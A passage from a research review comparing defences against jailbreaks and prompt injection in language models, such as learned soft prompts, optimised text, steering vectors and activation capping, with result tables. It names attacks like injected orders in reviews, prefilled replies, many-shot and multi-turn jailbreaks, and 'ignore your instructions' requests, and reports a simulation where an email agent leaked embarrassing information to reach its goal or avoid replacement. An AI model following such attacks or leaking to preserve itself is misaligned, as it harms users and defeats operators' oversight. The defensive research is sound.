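The operator could instead fix the score at 5 whatever the user types. No text could then lower the score at that layer, but the model would refuse everything. To be useful, the steering has to depend on the request, and an attacker can then try to word a harmful request so that the steering isn't applied.

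## Do learned soft prompts and prefixes hold up better than written defensive prompts?

Soft prompts and prefixes compete with the user's text for attention, so their design doesn't guarantee that they will resist jailbreaks. They might still do better than written rules because they can be trained on thousands of examples. In *Soft Begging*, Ostermann, Baum and colleagues (2024) likened a written plea to ignore harmful instructions to begging. They conjectured that a soft prompt trained to do the same job would always work better, but they had no results to report yet.

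Most later studies found that soft prompts worked better than written ones. But the soft prompt's advantage could come from its form or from training, because an optimiser has usually fitted it to examples, while a person wrote the text prompt by hand. It would be fairer to compare soft prompts with text optimised for the same job, but only a few studies do this.

### Five vectors against prompt injection

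Suppose the supermarket's assistant summarises customer reviews, and one review ends with an order to recommend a particular brand. This is prompt injection. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained soft prompts to make models ignore such orders. Each soft prompt consists of five vectors placed before the rest of the input. The model's developer would train and publish the soft prompts, and each operator could decide whether to use them.

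The team started with 51,000 ordinary instructions and had the undefended model answer them. They left half of the inputs alone and inserted a hostile instruction into the other half, but kept the original answers as the targets. Training then minimised

L(t) = −log p(y | [t; x])

where t is the five vectors, x is the input (with or without an injection) and y is the answer the model gave to the clean version. Only t changes, which is about 20,000 numbers. The model learns to answer as if the injection weren't there. Using the model's own answers as targets also helps to preserve its usual style and quality.

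Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Falcon3-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows attack success rates averaged over the four models. The prewritten attacks come from the largest benchmark, TaskTracker, which has over 31,000 examples. The optimised attack was tested on a smaller benchmark. In it, the attacker used the model's gradients to search for more effective hostile text.

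| Defence | Prewritten attacks | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 95.2% |
| Written warning not to follow instructions in the data | 27.2% | 97.9% |
| Written reminder of the user's task after the data | 11.0% | 99.8% |
| Text prompt optimised by a language model | 20.6% | 69.5% |
| Five learned vectors | 0.24% | 48.8% |
| Retraining the model (three methods) | 0.20–0.51% | 29–38% |

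Against prewritten attacks, the five vectors worked about as well as retraining, while the written warning had no effect. The optimised attack still succeeded about half the time, with rates ranging from 25% on Llama-3.1-8B to 74% on Qwen2.5-7B. The attacker could only enter text, but knew the five vectors and could account for them while searching for an attack.

The vectors had little effect on answer quality. A judge compared each model's answers with GPT-4's, and the share of the model's answers it preferred changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. But this depended on where the vectors went. With vectors trained for the end of the input to Llama-3.1-8B, the simple attacks never worked, but the share of preferred answers fell from 29% to 5%. The number of vectors also mattered for some models. One was enough for the two Llama models, while Falcon3 still followed 70% of simple injections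 with one vector and 5% with five.

### Would the right words have worked as well?

Chen and colleagues attribute the learned vectors' stronger defense to a larger search space, since the vectors don't have to match words. The learned vectors were very different from word embeddings. In Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values in a word's embedding add up to 34 on average, compared with 4,332 for a learned vector. The researchers concluded that it would be almost impossible to find vocabulary tokens that defend as well.

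Results from different starting points partly support this. A single vector that started from random numbers, which are larger than those in word embeddings, cut the success rate of simple attacks on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.5%. A vector that started from the embedding of a space character cut it only to 7.7%. With 20 vectors, even starting from an English sentence cut attack success to zero, but the judge preferred 26% of the model's answers, compared with 29% for a random start.

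The difference in size shows that no word has an embedding similar to the learned vectors, but a written prompt might still have a similar effect. To match the learned defense, a defender only needs text that makes the model produce the same output.

The optimised text prompt in the table is a partial test of this. On Llama-3-8B, it was as secure as the five vectors, with 0.25% success for prewritten attacks (against 0.27%) and 32% for the optimised attack (against 38%). But it made the model far less useful. On one benchmark, the judge preferred the model's answers half the time with no defence, 52% of the time with the five vectors, and 1.1% of the time with the optimised text. On Falcon3 and Qwen2.5, even simple attacks succeeded slightly more often with the optimised text than with no defence.

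This comparison isn't quite fair to text, because the search for text prompts was weaker. GPT-4o judged the results and suggested better wording for 150 rounds of eight examples each. That search used 1,200 examples and no gradients, while the search for vectors used 51,000 examples and gradients. The experiment shows that vectors made it easier to find a defence that left the model useful, but not how much of that came from the vectors and how much from the better search.

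### Tuning a written safety prompt

Chen and colleagues say their vectors don't apply to jailbreaks. In a jailbreak, the model has no honest user's instruction to follow instead, so the defence has to make the model refuse some users and not others.

Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) found in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* that written safety prompts tend to push models towards refusing harmless questions as well as harmful ones. They gave eight open models 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions with matching verbs, such as how to construct a false narrative and how to construct a sturdy bridge. The models' internal states separated the two kinds of question without a safety prompt, and adding one didn't noticeably sharpen the distinction. It mostly moved the internal states for both kinds towards refusal. With Llama 2's official safety prompt, for example, Llama-2-7B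 refused 21% of the harmless questions, up from 4%.

The wording of the safety prompt also mattered. An early Mistral model complied with 65% of the harmful questions without a safety prompt, 20% with the Llama 2 prompt and 55% with a shortened version of it.

Zheng and colleagues then took the embeddings of a written safety prompt and adjusted them by gradient descent. They call the method directed representation optimisation, or DRO. Let f be a score that rises as refusal becomes more likely, calculated from the model's internal state at the end of the input. If d is the change in f when the adjusted prompt replaces the original, the main part of the training loss is

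- −log σ(d) for a harmful question
- −log(1 − σ(d)) for a harmless one

where σ squeezes d into the range from 0 to 1. Minimising the loss raises the refusal score for harmful questions and lowers it for harmless ones. A steering vector of constant size can't do this, but a soft prompt can, because its effect depends on the question. On a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, tuning reduced compliance from 10.3% to 1.4%.

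The tuned prompt and the written one have the same length and starting point, so this is good evidence that tuning helps. But Zheng and colleagues changed the embeddings freely from the start, so the result doesn't show whether tuning the words would have helped as much.

### Optimised text as a rival

*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) introduces RPO, a method that tunes 20 ordinary tokens for the operator to add after the user's message. RPO alternates between finding the jailbreak that works best against the current tokens and revising the tokens to resist it. To revise them, it uses gradients to pick promising replacements for individual tokens, then keeps the ones that make a refusal most likely.

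Zhou and colleagues tuned the tokens on Llama-2-7B and also tested them on other models. Against an attack in which a language model keeps rewording a request until it works, the tokens cut the success rate from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B and from 50% to 6% on GPT-4. Rerunning the attack with the defence in place raised the rate on Vicuna only to 20%. On a broader benchmark, where four of the six attacks were new to the defence, the average success rate fell less, from 48% to 30% on Vicuna and from 19% to 16% on GPT-4.

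The tests on GPT-4 show an advantage of written prompts over soft prompts. An operator can send the same text to any model, including one it rents and can't inspect, while a soft prompt is fitted to one model's embedding space.

RPO also shows that an instruction can be text without stating a rule. Its suffix consists of ordinary tokens, but the search doesn't require them to form a meaningful sentence, and Zhou and colleagues leave meaningful suffixes to future work. A user can't argue with a string of tokens that doesn't state a rule, but the model can still quote it, and some replies did mention the suffix.

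*Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares RPO, DRO and prompt adversarial tuning (PAT), which optimises a text prefix. The table gives the average success rate over nine types of attack.

| Model | No defence | Optimised text (PAT) | Optimised text (RPO) | Soft prompt (DRO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.8% | 5.7% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
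| DeepSeek-7B | 59.5% | 62.1% | 58.0% | 40.1% |
| Vicuna-13B | 35.4% | 21.3% | 3.0% | 16.2% |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 3.5% | 6.1% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 71.2% | 69.3% | 71.4% | 62.9% |

The soft prompt beat PAT on all five models but beat RPO on only three. Averaged over the models, attacks succeeded 28% of the time against RPO and 25% against the soft prompt, a small difference compared with the variation between models. Neither RPO nor the soft prompt protected OpenChat much.

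The soft prompt and RPO differed more on harmless requests. Obidov and colleagues used 500 that sound alarming, such as one from a student who "bombed" a test and wants help with an apology. On average, the models answered 89% of these with the soft prompt and 68% with RPO. RPO had its best result on Vicuna, but there the model answered only 12% of the harmless requests. Zhou and colleagues had found that RPO didn't cause unnecessary refusals, so its effect may depend heavily on how close the harmless requests are to harmful ones.

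DRO and RPO have different training objectives and go in different places, so comparing them isn't a clean test of words against vectors either. Still, the result agrees with the DefensiveTokens result on Llama-3-8B, where optimised text provided similar security but made the model less useful. The main benefit of free vectors may be precision, since they can be adjusted in smaller steps than words can. But Llama-3-8B's accuracy on a general knowledge test still fell from 65% to 47% with DRO's soft prompt, and to 48% with RPO.

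### Fixed vectors and vectors that depend on the request

Letting the signal change with the request produced larger gains. *Sysformer* (Sharma, Jin and colleagues, 2025) puts a small transformer in front of a chat model, which is left unchanged. The transformer reads the embeddings of the system prompt and the user's message, then outputs new system prompt embeddings for that message. It is trained to make the chat model refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, with an optional penalty for moving too far from the original system prompt.

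The team measured the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests, which would be 100 points for a perfect defence. They compared Sysformer with a written system prompt and with a fixed soft prompt trained on the same objectives. On the JailbreakBench requests, the fixed soft prompt improved on the written one by 0 to 13 points, depending on the model. Sysformer improved on it by 20 to 63 points.

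The test used only 30 harmful and 30 harmless requests, so even a 13-point difference amounts to four requests. On a second benchmark with about three times as many harmful requests, the fixed soft prompt gained at most 2 points. Sharma and colleagues had trained it on the same data, so most of the benefit evidently came from adapting to the request, not from replacing words with vectors.

These were mostly plain harmful requests. When the team applied 16 types of jailbreak to them, Sysformer did no better than the other two defences. It improved only after they added examples of six types to its training data. They then tested four of the models on 28 types, 22 of which were not in the training data, and the average refusal rate ranged from 48% to 73%. The protection therefore extended to new attacks, but many still got through.

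Obidov and colleagues' own method, DDPO, runs the request through part of the model and takes the internal state at the last token. A small network converts this state into a single new vector, which is added to the sequence at the same layer, after the user's message. All later layers can attend to it. The method uses the layer where the internal states for harmful and harmless requests differ most, which was between 62% and 81% of the way through each model.

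The team trained the small network on only 50 jailbreak examples of two types, then tested it on nine types. The jailbreaks' average success rate was between 0.4% and 1.4% on all five models, including OpenChat, where it had been 71%. The models still answered 93% to 98% of the alarming but harmless requests.

To find out why the defence worked, Obidov and colleagues also trained a fixed vector for the same layer on the same data. With this vector, the average attack success rate ranged from 10% to 79%, and on Llama-3-8B, Vicuna and OpenChat it was higher than with no defence. The fixed vector contained no words, was optimised on jailbreaks and entered the model at a well-chosen layer, but these features weren't enough to protect some models. The original defence worked better because it adapted to each request.

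But when the signal depends on the request, the user has some influence over it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a new weakness, though they expect it to be hard to exploit. An attacker could search for wording that leads the network generating the vector to treat a harmful request as harmless. Obidov and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the model's weights, but they don't say whether they reran the attack searches with DDPO in place. The very low attack success rates with DDPO may therefore apply only to attacks designed for the undefended model.

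### A reminder in the middle of the answer

A defence can also adapt by acting only when an answer starts to go wrong. Tang, Xin and colleagues (2025, *The Safety Reminder*) noticed that models which accept images sometimes began a harmful answer and only pointed out the danger towards the end. They trained four vectors to make this reaction come earlier. During training, the model receives a harmful request, the beginning of a harmful answer and then the four vectors, and the target is a refusal. In use, a detector checks the model's internal state every 16 tokens and inserts the vectors if it classifies the answer as harmful with at least 90% confidence.

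The team compared this with AdaShield, which picks a written safety prompt to suit each request, and with an ordinary soft prompt at the start of the input. On benchmarks of harmful requests, the ordinary soft prompt already kept average attack success rates below 4% on all three models. The table shows the results for images that an attacker had optimised to produce harmful answers.

| Model | No defence | Written prompts (AdaShield) | Soft prompt at the start | Safety Reminder |
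|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 92% | 62% | 4% |
| MiniGPT-v2-7B | 92% | 51% | 22% | 5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 95% | 20% | 53% | 8% |

The soft prompt at the start lost much of its effect on attacks that its training hadn't covered. On Qwen2-VL, the written prompts did better. They made the model refuse more harmless requests (26%, against 17% with the soft prompt), but the soft prompt reduced the model's general ability more, lowering its score on a standard test from 59 to 31. So a soft prompt isn't reliably better than written text, at least when the text can vary with the request.

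The Safety Reminder did much better than both, which could be because it acts close to the harmful text, can act repeatedly, or has a detector. In a separate test, the detector caught between 94% and 98.5% of harmful prompts, so an operator might do nearly as well by stopping the answer and printing a standard refusal. Tang and colleagues didn't test an English reminder at the same point in the answer, which would have shown whether the vectors were necessary. They also left optimised text attacks to future work.

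### Copying a guard model

Many operators use a guard model, a second language model that checks each answer and replaces unsafe ones with a refusal. Running a second model takes too much memory for most phones. In the Qualcomm study *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings*, Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues (2026) trained 100 soft prompt vectors to make a small model behave as if it had a guard. The vectors increase memory use by less than 1%.

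For a request x, let p(r | x) be the probability that the model and guard together return the reply r, and q(r | x) the probability that the model returns it with the soft prompt alone. Training tries to reduce the total variation distance between them:

D = ½ Σ |p(r | x) − q(r | x)|

where the sum covers every possible reply. If D is zero, the two systems behave identically. Alfarra and colleagues also prove that if a test gives each reply a score between −1 and 1, the average scores of the two systems differ by at most 2D. This sounds like a safety guarantee, but D can be different for every request. Training lowers its average over the training requests, and a jailbreak that looks nothing like them may still have a large D.

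The soft prompt helped against jailbreaks. Under a well-known role-play attack, it raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's share of safe replies from 37% to 77%. On a separate collection of jailbreaks, the share rose by just over 5 percentage points. A larger model from the same family as the guard judged these replies, so some of the improvement may reflect that family's criteria for safety. When a guard from another family judged replies to plain harmful requests, the 3B model scored 95.8% without the soft prompt and 98.5% with it.

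The training objective greatly affected how often the model refused safe requests. The 3B model refused 27% of a set of safe requests to begin with, and 36% with the soft prompt, about the same as with the guard. When the team trained the same number of vectors with another common measure of distance, the model refused 85%. Soft prompts also have no built-in tendency towards safety. *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (2024) describes how to train one soft prompt for refusal and an opposite one for compliance, each starting from written text.

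Alfarra and colleagues compared their soft prompts with LoRA, which makes small changes to the model's weights, and with a trained steering vector. LoRA helped less than soft prompts, even with the same number of trainable values. The steering vector helped slightly on the 1B model but made the 3B model less safe, which the team attributed to the vector's limited capacity. They didn't test a written safety prompt, whether optimised or not, so the study provides little evidence about whether one would have worked. They also expect that a strong attacker with white-box access could break the soft-prompt defence.

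### Are prefixes any tougher?

A prefix has more freedom than a soft prompt, but early tests suggest that this doesn't make it robust. Yang and Liu (2022), in *On Robust Prefix-Tuning for Text Classification*, trained prefixes that turned GPT-2 into a text classifier. It was right 92% of the time when judging whether normal film reviews were positive. Accuracy fell to 17% when an attacker replaced words with synonyms, and to 2% when the attacker swapped characters for similar-looking ones. In one example, changing one letter in "remember" turned a positive verdict into a negative one. Adding the same few tokens, chosen by the attacker, to every review reduced accuracy to 5%.

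Training the prefix on perturbed embeddings helped only a little. It raised accuracy from 17% to 31% with synonyms but didn't improve it with the hostile tokens.

Yang and Liu's repair adds a second prefix when the classifier is already in use. They first record the model's internal states on training examples that it classifies correctly, and find the few directions in which those states mostly vary. If H contains the states for a new batch of reviews, and Q projects them onto those directions, the part that doesn't fit is H(I − Q), where I is the identity matrix. They then tune the second prefix to minimise

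‖H(I − Q)‖²

added up over the first three layers. This pulls the model's states back towards those it has when it is right, and doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Accuracy rose from 17% to 50% with synonyms, from 2% to 45% with swapped characters and from 5% to 86% with the hostile tokens.

As with Sysformer and DDPO, the improvement came from fitting the vectors to the input. The original prefix also used optimised vectors instead of words, at every layer, but it still failed when a few letters changed.

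These experiments don't show how well a prefix would resist jailbreaks. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and changing the label a model gives a film review is quite different from getting a chat model to answer a harmful request. Yang and Liu also didn't compare prefixes with written prompts, and a direct test of the two against jailbreaks may not exist. Obidov and colleagues describe DDPO as the first jailbreak defence to use trained vectors inside the model's layers in this way. Their fixed vector is the closest thing to a test of a prefix. It did badly, but it was applied at only one layer and placed after the user's message. A prefix can reproduce anything a soft prompt does, so in principle it could match DRO, but nobody seems to have tested this.

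### Marking where each token came from

Some researchers use vectors to mark where text came from rather than to give an instruction. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE) adds a learned vector to each token's embedding, showing whether the token came from the system prompt, the user or outside material. A related method, ASIDE, rotates the embeddings of outside material, so the same word has different embeddings in an instruction and in a document.

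The model has to learn what these marks mean, so they can't be added to a finished model as a soft prompt can. Chen and colleagues therefore class ISE with the defences that retrain the model. But the marks address forgery directly, because the software assigns them according to where the text came from. A hostile review written in the operator's style still doesn't get the operator's mark.

This is most useful against prompt injection, where the model shouldn't follow any instructions in outside text. A jailbreak comes from a user who is entitled to give instructions, and the mark would correctly identify it as the user's. In the supermarket example, the mark would show that the question about painkillers for a novel came from a customer, not the shop, but that wouldn't settle whether the model should answer it.

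## Do steering vectors hold where system prompts fail?

In theory, a steering vector that acts on every token of an answer should hold up better than a system prompt when a conversation runs long or the user argues. Several teams have tested both against the same attacks. The vectors held up better in most tests, but they often degraded the model's ordinary answers more than system prompts did.

### An early result on Llama 2

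In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) made a steering vector from the difference between good and bad replies to harmful requests. They added it at every token in 21 layers of Llama-2-7B-chat. For comparison, they wrote two system prompts that told the model to be more cautious.

The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded. In the second, the attacker writes the beginning of the model's reply and the model continues it. Answer quality is the score on MT-Bench, which rates out of ten how well a model handles ordinary conversations.

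| Defence | Ordinary jailbreaks | Attacker starts the reply | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Moderate steering | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Strong steering | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| First cautious system prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |
| Second cautious system prompt | 15.2% | 88% | 4.44 |

Both system prompts stopped more ordinary jailbreaks than the vector did at any strength. They also made the model refuse many harmless requests, which is why answer quality fell so far. But they barely helped when the attacker had written the start of the reply. Strong steering did better there, although it stopped only nine more requests out of 50 than having no defence did.

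The abstract reports a 44% cut in jailbreak success, but not from steering alone. The team first trained the model to answer harmless questions the same way with or without the vector, then combined this with separate safety training and steered the resulting model. The results table shows the success rate falling from 20.3% to 13.5% with this combination, a cut of about a third. Safety training alone lowered it to 14.3%, so the vector added little.

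### When users tell the model to ignore its instructions

Stickland and colleagues computed their vector by subtraction. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* trains its vectors with a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS). Each vector represents one concept, such as "terms related to apple trees". The training data consists of 72 instructions, each with an ordinary answer y and an answer yᶜ that includes the concept.

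Let L be the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to an answer. Training tries to increase two quantities:

- Δ⁺ = β⁺L(yᶜ) − L(y), calculated with the vector added at a random strength
- Δ⁻ = β⁻L(y) − L(yᶜ), calculated after removing any part of the residual stream that points in the vector's direction

The weights β⁺ and β⁻ are at least 1 and grow when the unsteered model assigns the preferred answer a low probability. The loss is −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻), where σ again maps a number to between 0 and 1. Training therefore optimizes for a direction that brings the concept in when the direction is present and keeps it out when the direction is absent. To suppress a concept at inference, the team adds the vector with a negative strength.

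For each answer, the team scores three things from 0 to 2: whether the concept is absent, whether the answer does what the user asked, and whether it reads fluently. The final score is their harmonic mean, so one low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 give 1.0, where an ordinary average would give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the final score zero, so a defence can't score well by making the model produce gibberish.

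The tests covered four Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. In the first test, a language model had rewritten the users' requests to invite the forbidden concept, but the requests contained no jailbreak. In the second, users explicitly told the model not to follow its system prompt. The table gives scores for the three largest models, and higher scores are better.

| Model | No jailbreak, system prompt | No jailbreak, steering | Told to ignore, system prompt | Told to ignore, steering |
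|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.447 | 1.100 | 0.561 | 0.952 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.297 | 1.035 | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.258 | 1.031 | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The system prompt did better than steering on every model until a jailbreak was added, when steering did better on every model. The system prompt also did worse on larger models. The team thinks this is because models that are better at following instructions are also better at following an instruction to disregard earlier ones.

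Steering and prompting can be compared fairly only within each test. The first test used subjects such as apple trees, while the second used 20 rules about what an answer may contain, such as a telephone number, and simple programs checked whether the model had followed them. Because the tests differ in this way, the system prompt's drop of about a point across its row can't be attributed to the attack.

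Steering's advantage also depended on the layer where the vector was applied. The table shows Gemma-2-9B with the vector at layer 20. At layer 31, steering scored 0.518 under attack, slightly below the system prompt. Even 0.734 is not a high score out of 2. The score combines three measures, so we can't tell from it whether the 27B model was breaking the rule or writing worse answers.

The team also tried putting the system prompt after the user's message. This worked worse when the user had told the model to ignore its instructions, scoring 0.135 on the 27B model. But it helped against many-shot jailbreaking, in which the attacker fills the prompt with examples of the model breaking the rule. On Gemma-3-12B, steering was much better against this attack than a system prompt at the start of the input, but only about as good as one at the end. So an operator worried about long inputs could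 get much the same protection as steering by moving the system prompt to the end, if the operator can accept the risk that the model repeats the prompt.

### What a robust vector costs

Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in reverse in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*. They tried to make two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-32B include a concept in every answer, while the user's message told the model to leave it out. A written instruction to include the concept was the easiest to override. Vectors trained on preferences, as in RePS, and added at full strength to every token were the hardest to override.

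Those same vectors left the models almost unable to do arithmetic. The table shows accuracy on a short version of GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

| Model | No steering | Written instruction | Vector at four tokens | Vector at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 50.3% | 5.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 66.8% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 79.2% | 6.9% |

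The vector harmed the models' performance far more than the written instruction did, although both required them to bring up the Golden Gate Bridge while doing sums. Some loss is to be expected from combining the two tasks. Reducing the vector to 80% or 50% of its strength made it less harmful but also less robust.

The four-token vector was a better compromise because it resisted users more than the written instruction did and left much more of the model's ability intact. Bao and colleagues added it only to the first two and last two tokens of the prompt, and trained both its strength and its direction.

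The maths prompts averaged about 1,000 tokens, and the written instruction still did best overall at getting the concept into a fluent and relevant answer. Like a prompt, the four-token vector has to influence the answer through attention. In these longer prompts, it had a weaker effect on the Gemma models than the vector added at every token. It did better on Qwen, mainly because the vector at every token spoiled the writing. A system prompt evidently doesn't fade much in 1,000 tokens, so any advantage for steering has to come from longer conversations.

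### Vectors trained on a constitution

Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional Adapters*, tested much longer inputs. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about the values and conduct it wants from them. Claude Opus 5 used it to write about 18,000 documents, mostly short stories about a well-behaved AI, plus conversations in which an assistant gives advice on a difficult problem. None contained a jailbreak or a harmful request.

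The researchers trained steering vectors on these documents by ordinary next-token prediction. At every layer, and for every token, the model's state h becomes

h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

where v is the direction and α the overall strength. The learned values w and b determine how strongly the vector acts on this token. If w·h + b is negative, it doesn't act at all. This is the form that Heyman and Vandeputte used to imitate prompts.

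Training on any large set of machine-written documents also changes a model's style and can weaken its refusals. To cancel this effect, Lowet and Kurzeja trained a second set of vectors on documents derived from a handbook about careful work, which didn't cover values. The final method adds the constitution vectors and subtracts these control vectors. With only the control vectors added, an attack that keeps rewording its request succeeded almost every time, compared with 44% of the time on the undefended model. Reversing their sign also made the model less safe, so the control vectors weren't simply the opposite of refusal.

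The main experiments used Qwen3.5-4B and included three methods for comparison. Two were system prompts, one a short instruction to refuse harmful requests and the other a summary of the constitution about 7,700 tokens long. The team tried 20 versions of each and found no large differences between them. The third method was a refusal vector, a constant push along the model's refusal direction.

The table shows how many percentage points each defence reduced the attack success rate by. The "fixed jailbreaks" column averages four kinds of prewritten attack. In Crescendo and ActorAttack, another model writes the user's messages over many turns and adapts them to the replies. The last column shows how many more harmless requests the model refused on a test called XSTest. The researchers trained the constitution vectors three times from different random seeds.

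| Defence | Fixed jailbreaks | Crescendo | ActorAttack | Added refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short safety prompt | 22 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Constitution summary as a prompt | 23 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Refusal vector | 24 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Constitution minus control, seed 1 | 14 | 4 | 28 | 11 |
| Constitution minus control, seed 2 | 25 | 14 | 51 | 20 |
| Constitution minus control, seed 3 | 32 | 28 | 53 | 32 |

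The system prompts worked about as well as the vectors against short, fixed jailbreaks. These attacks succeeded 35% of the time on average without a defence, and both kinds of defence stopped most of them. The short safety prompt did better than the vectors against an attacker who sends 75 random variations of a request. It cut that attack's success rate by 61 points, compared with 52 for the refusal vector and an average of 47 for the constitution vectors.

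The results were very different for multi-turn attacks, where the system prompts reduced the success rate by only a few points. The constitution vectors reduced it by about 15 points on average before the control was subtracted, and by about 30 after. But these attacks had succeeded at least 95% of the time against the undefended model, so even with the best of the three seeds, Crescendo succeeded in 71% of cases and ActorAttack in 42%.

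With the seed that gave the best protection, the model also refused harmless requests most often. On XSTest, refusals rose from 5% to about 37%. Averaged over two over-refusal tests, refusals rose by 10 to 18 points with the refusal vector and the constitution-minus-control methods, somewhat more than with the system prompts. The vectors also lowered the model's score on a test of using software tools, from 78% to between 60% and 71%.

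A direct test of length put up to 65,536 tokens from a 1908 book on the history of horses between the system prompt and a jailbreak. The system prompt's protection shrank as the gap grew, until the model did worse than with no system prompt. The refusal vector and the constitution vectors, which act at every token, kept working. This is the clearest evidence so far that steering avoids dilution in practice. However, the test used only two jailbreak texts, and the system prompt always came before the book. A copy after the book might have worked better, as it did in the many-shot test on Gemma.

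The other results suggest that the vectors did better only partly because they contain no words. The refusal vector also contains no words and acts on every token, yet it reduced the success of Crescendo by only 8 points and of ActorAttack by 7. Lowet and Kurzeja also trained LoRA adapters on the same documents, which is a form of retraining rather than conditioning with a signal. The adapters' average gain against the multi-turn attacks was about 30 points, the same as for the vectors. The training documents seem to have mattered at least as much as the choice of vectors or adapters to store what the model learned from them.

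At every strength tested, the adapters also gave a better balance than the refusal vector between stopping multi-turn attacks and answering harmless requests. The constitution vectors beat the refusal vector on multi-turn attacks only at full strength or above, where over-refusal was higher.

System prompts also did poorly when nobody was attacking but the model might misbehave on its own. In one simulation, the model worked as an email agent and could leak embarrassing information to achieve its goal or avoid being replaced. Without a defence, it leaked the information 39% of the time. The short safety prompt made no real difference, the constitution summary roughly halved the rate, and the constitution vectors cut it to 1–5%.

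Results on three other small models, of up to 8 billion parameters, were similar but generally weaker and more variable. The team didn't test attackers with white-box access, who could have designed their text to counteract the vectors.

### A floor instead of a constant push

One way to limit the damage from steering is to intervene only when the model's state has moved too far. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) does this with a direction that separates a model's usual assistant persona from other characters it can play. Jailbreaks often work by giving the model another character. In tests on three models, 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt assigning such a character succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time. Without the character, the models gave harmful answers to at most 4.5% of the questions.

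Adding the direction as an ordinary steering vector made harmful answers much rarer. The models mostly still replied, but with something harmless. For example, when a steered Llama model playing an eco-extremist was asked how to disrupt a polluting business, it suggested organising a boycott.

The team then replaced the constant push with a floor, which they call activation capping. If v is the direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is the floor, the model's state h becomes

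h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If the floor is 5, a state that measures 2 along the direction moves up to 5, while a state that measures 7 stays as it is because it is already above the floor. The researchers set the floor close to the average for the model's normal replies, and applied it at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

With the best settings, the floor reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. This is a far better trade-off between safety and performance than the constant vectors achieved, and the models were larger. However, the reduction is relative to the unsteered model, not to a model with a written defence.

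A floor also suits how text moves a model along this direction. In long conversations between two models, the user's latest message largely predicted where the next reply would fall. Coding questions kept the model close to its usual persona, but conversations about the user's emotional problems or the model's own nature pulled it away, even without a jailbreak attempt. A floor intervenes mostly in the conversations that pull the model away, while a constant vector pushes equally hard in both kinds.

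About 40% of the harmful answers remained, partly because the direction measures how far the model is from its usual persona, not how dangerous the new one is. Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the usual one, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Text can't push the model below the floor at the layers where the floor applies, but the model can still become harmful by moving in some other direction.

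### A style that survived an override

*Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) uses steering to defend against distillation rather than jailbreaks. In distillation, a company cheaply copies an expensive model by training a smaller one on its answers. If the host suspects a customer of this, it steers the model into a style that is harder to learn from, such as dense jargon, while trying to keep the answers correct.

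The customer could respond by asking for plain English. The researchers tested this on Gemma-3-12B with a system prompt that told the model to ignore any request for jargon and explain a maths problem in simple words. This override completely removed jargon that came from a written instruction, but when the jargon came from a steering vector, the model kept using phrases like "pecuniary remittance".

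This example fits the results from RePS, but the paper it comes from shows only one answer of each kind and gives no success rate. The prompted answer calculates a babysitter's pay, while the steered one seems to be about saving up for a wallet, and the published extract stops before any arithmetic. A style is also easier to impose than a refusal, because the user still gets an answer and the model doesn't have to judge which requests are harmful.

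Ngo and Chattopadhyay also found that steering could last too long. Another of their styles makes the model digress before solving the problem. When the steering stayed on, the model rambled and never reached an answer, so they had to switch the vector off after 100 tokens. An operator who wants a rule to apply throughout a conversation can't switch the vector off partway through.

### What a vector can't spell out

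A vector could make the supermarket's assistant more reluctant to talk about medicine. Getting the assistant to tell customers that the pharmacist is in until six on weekdays would be much harder with a vector, though it takes only one sentence in a system prompt.

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared the two methods on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. They made each vector from 200 examples and added it at one layer. GPT-4.1 then rated from 0 to 100 how well the answers showed the intended behaviour.

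| Behaviour | Examples | Steering | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion, agreeableness | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour | Deception, sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | Pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Alan Turing | 51.4 | 89.1 |

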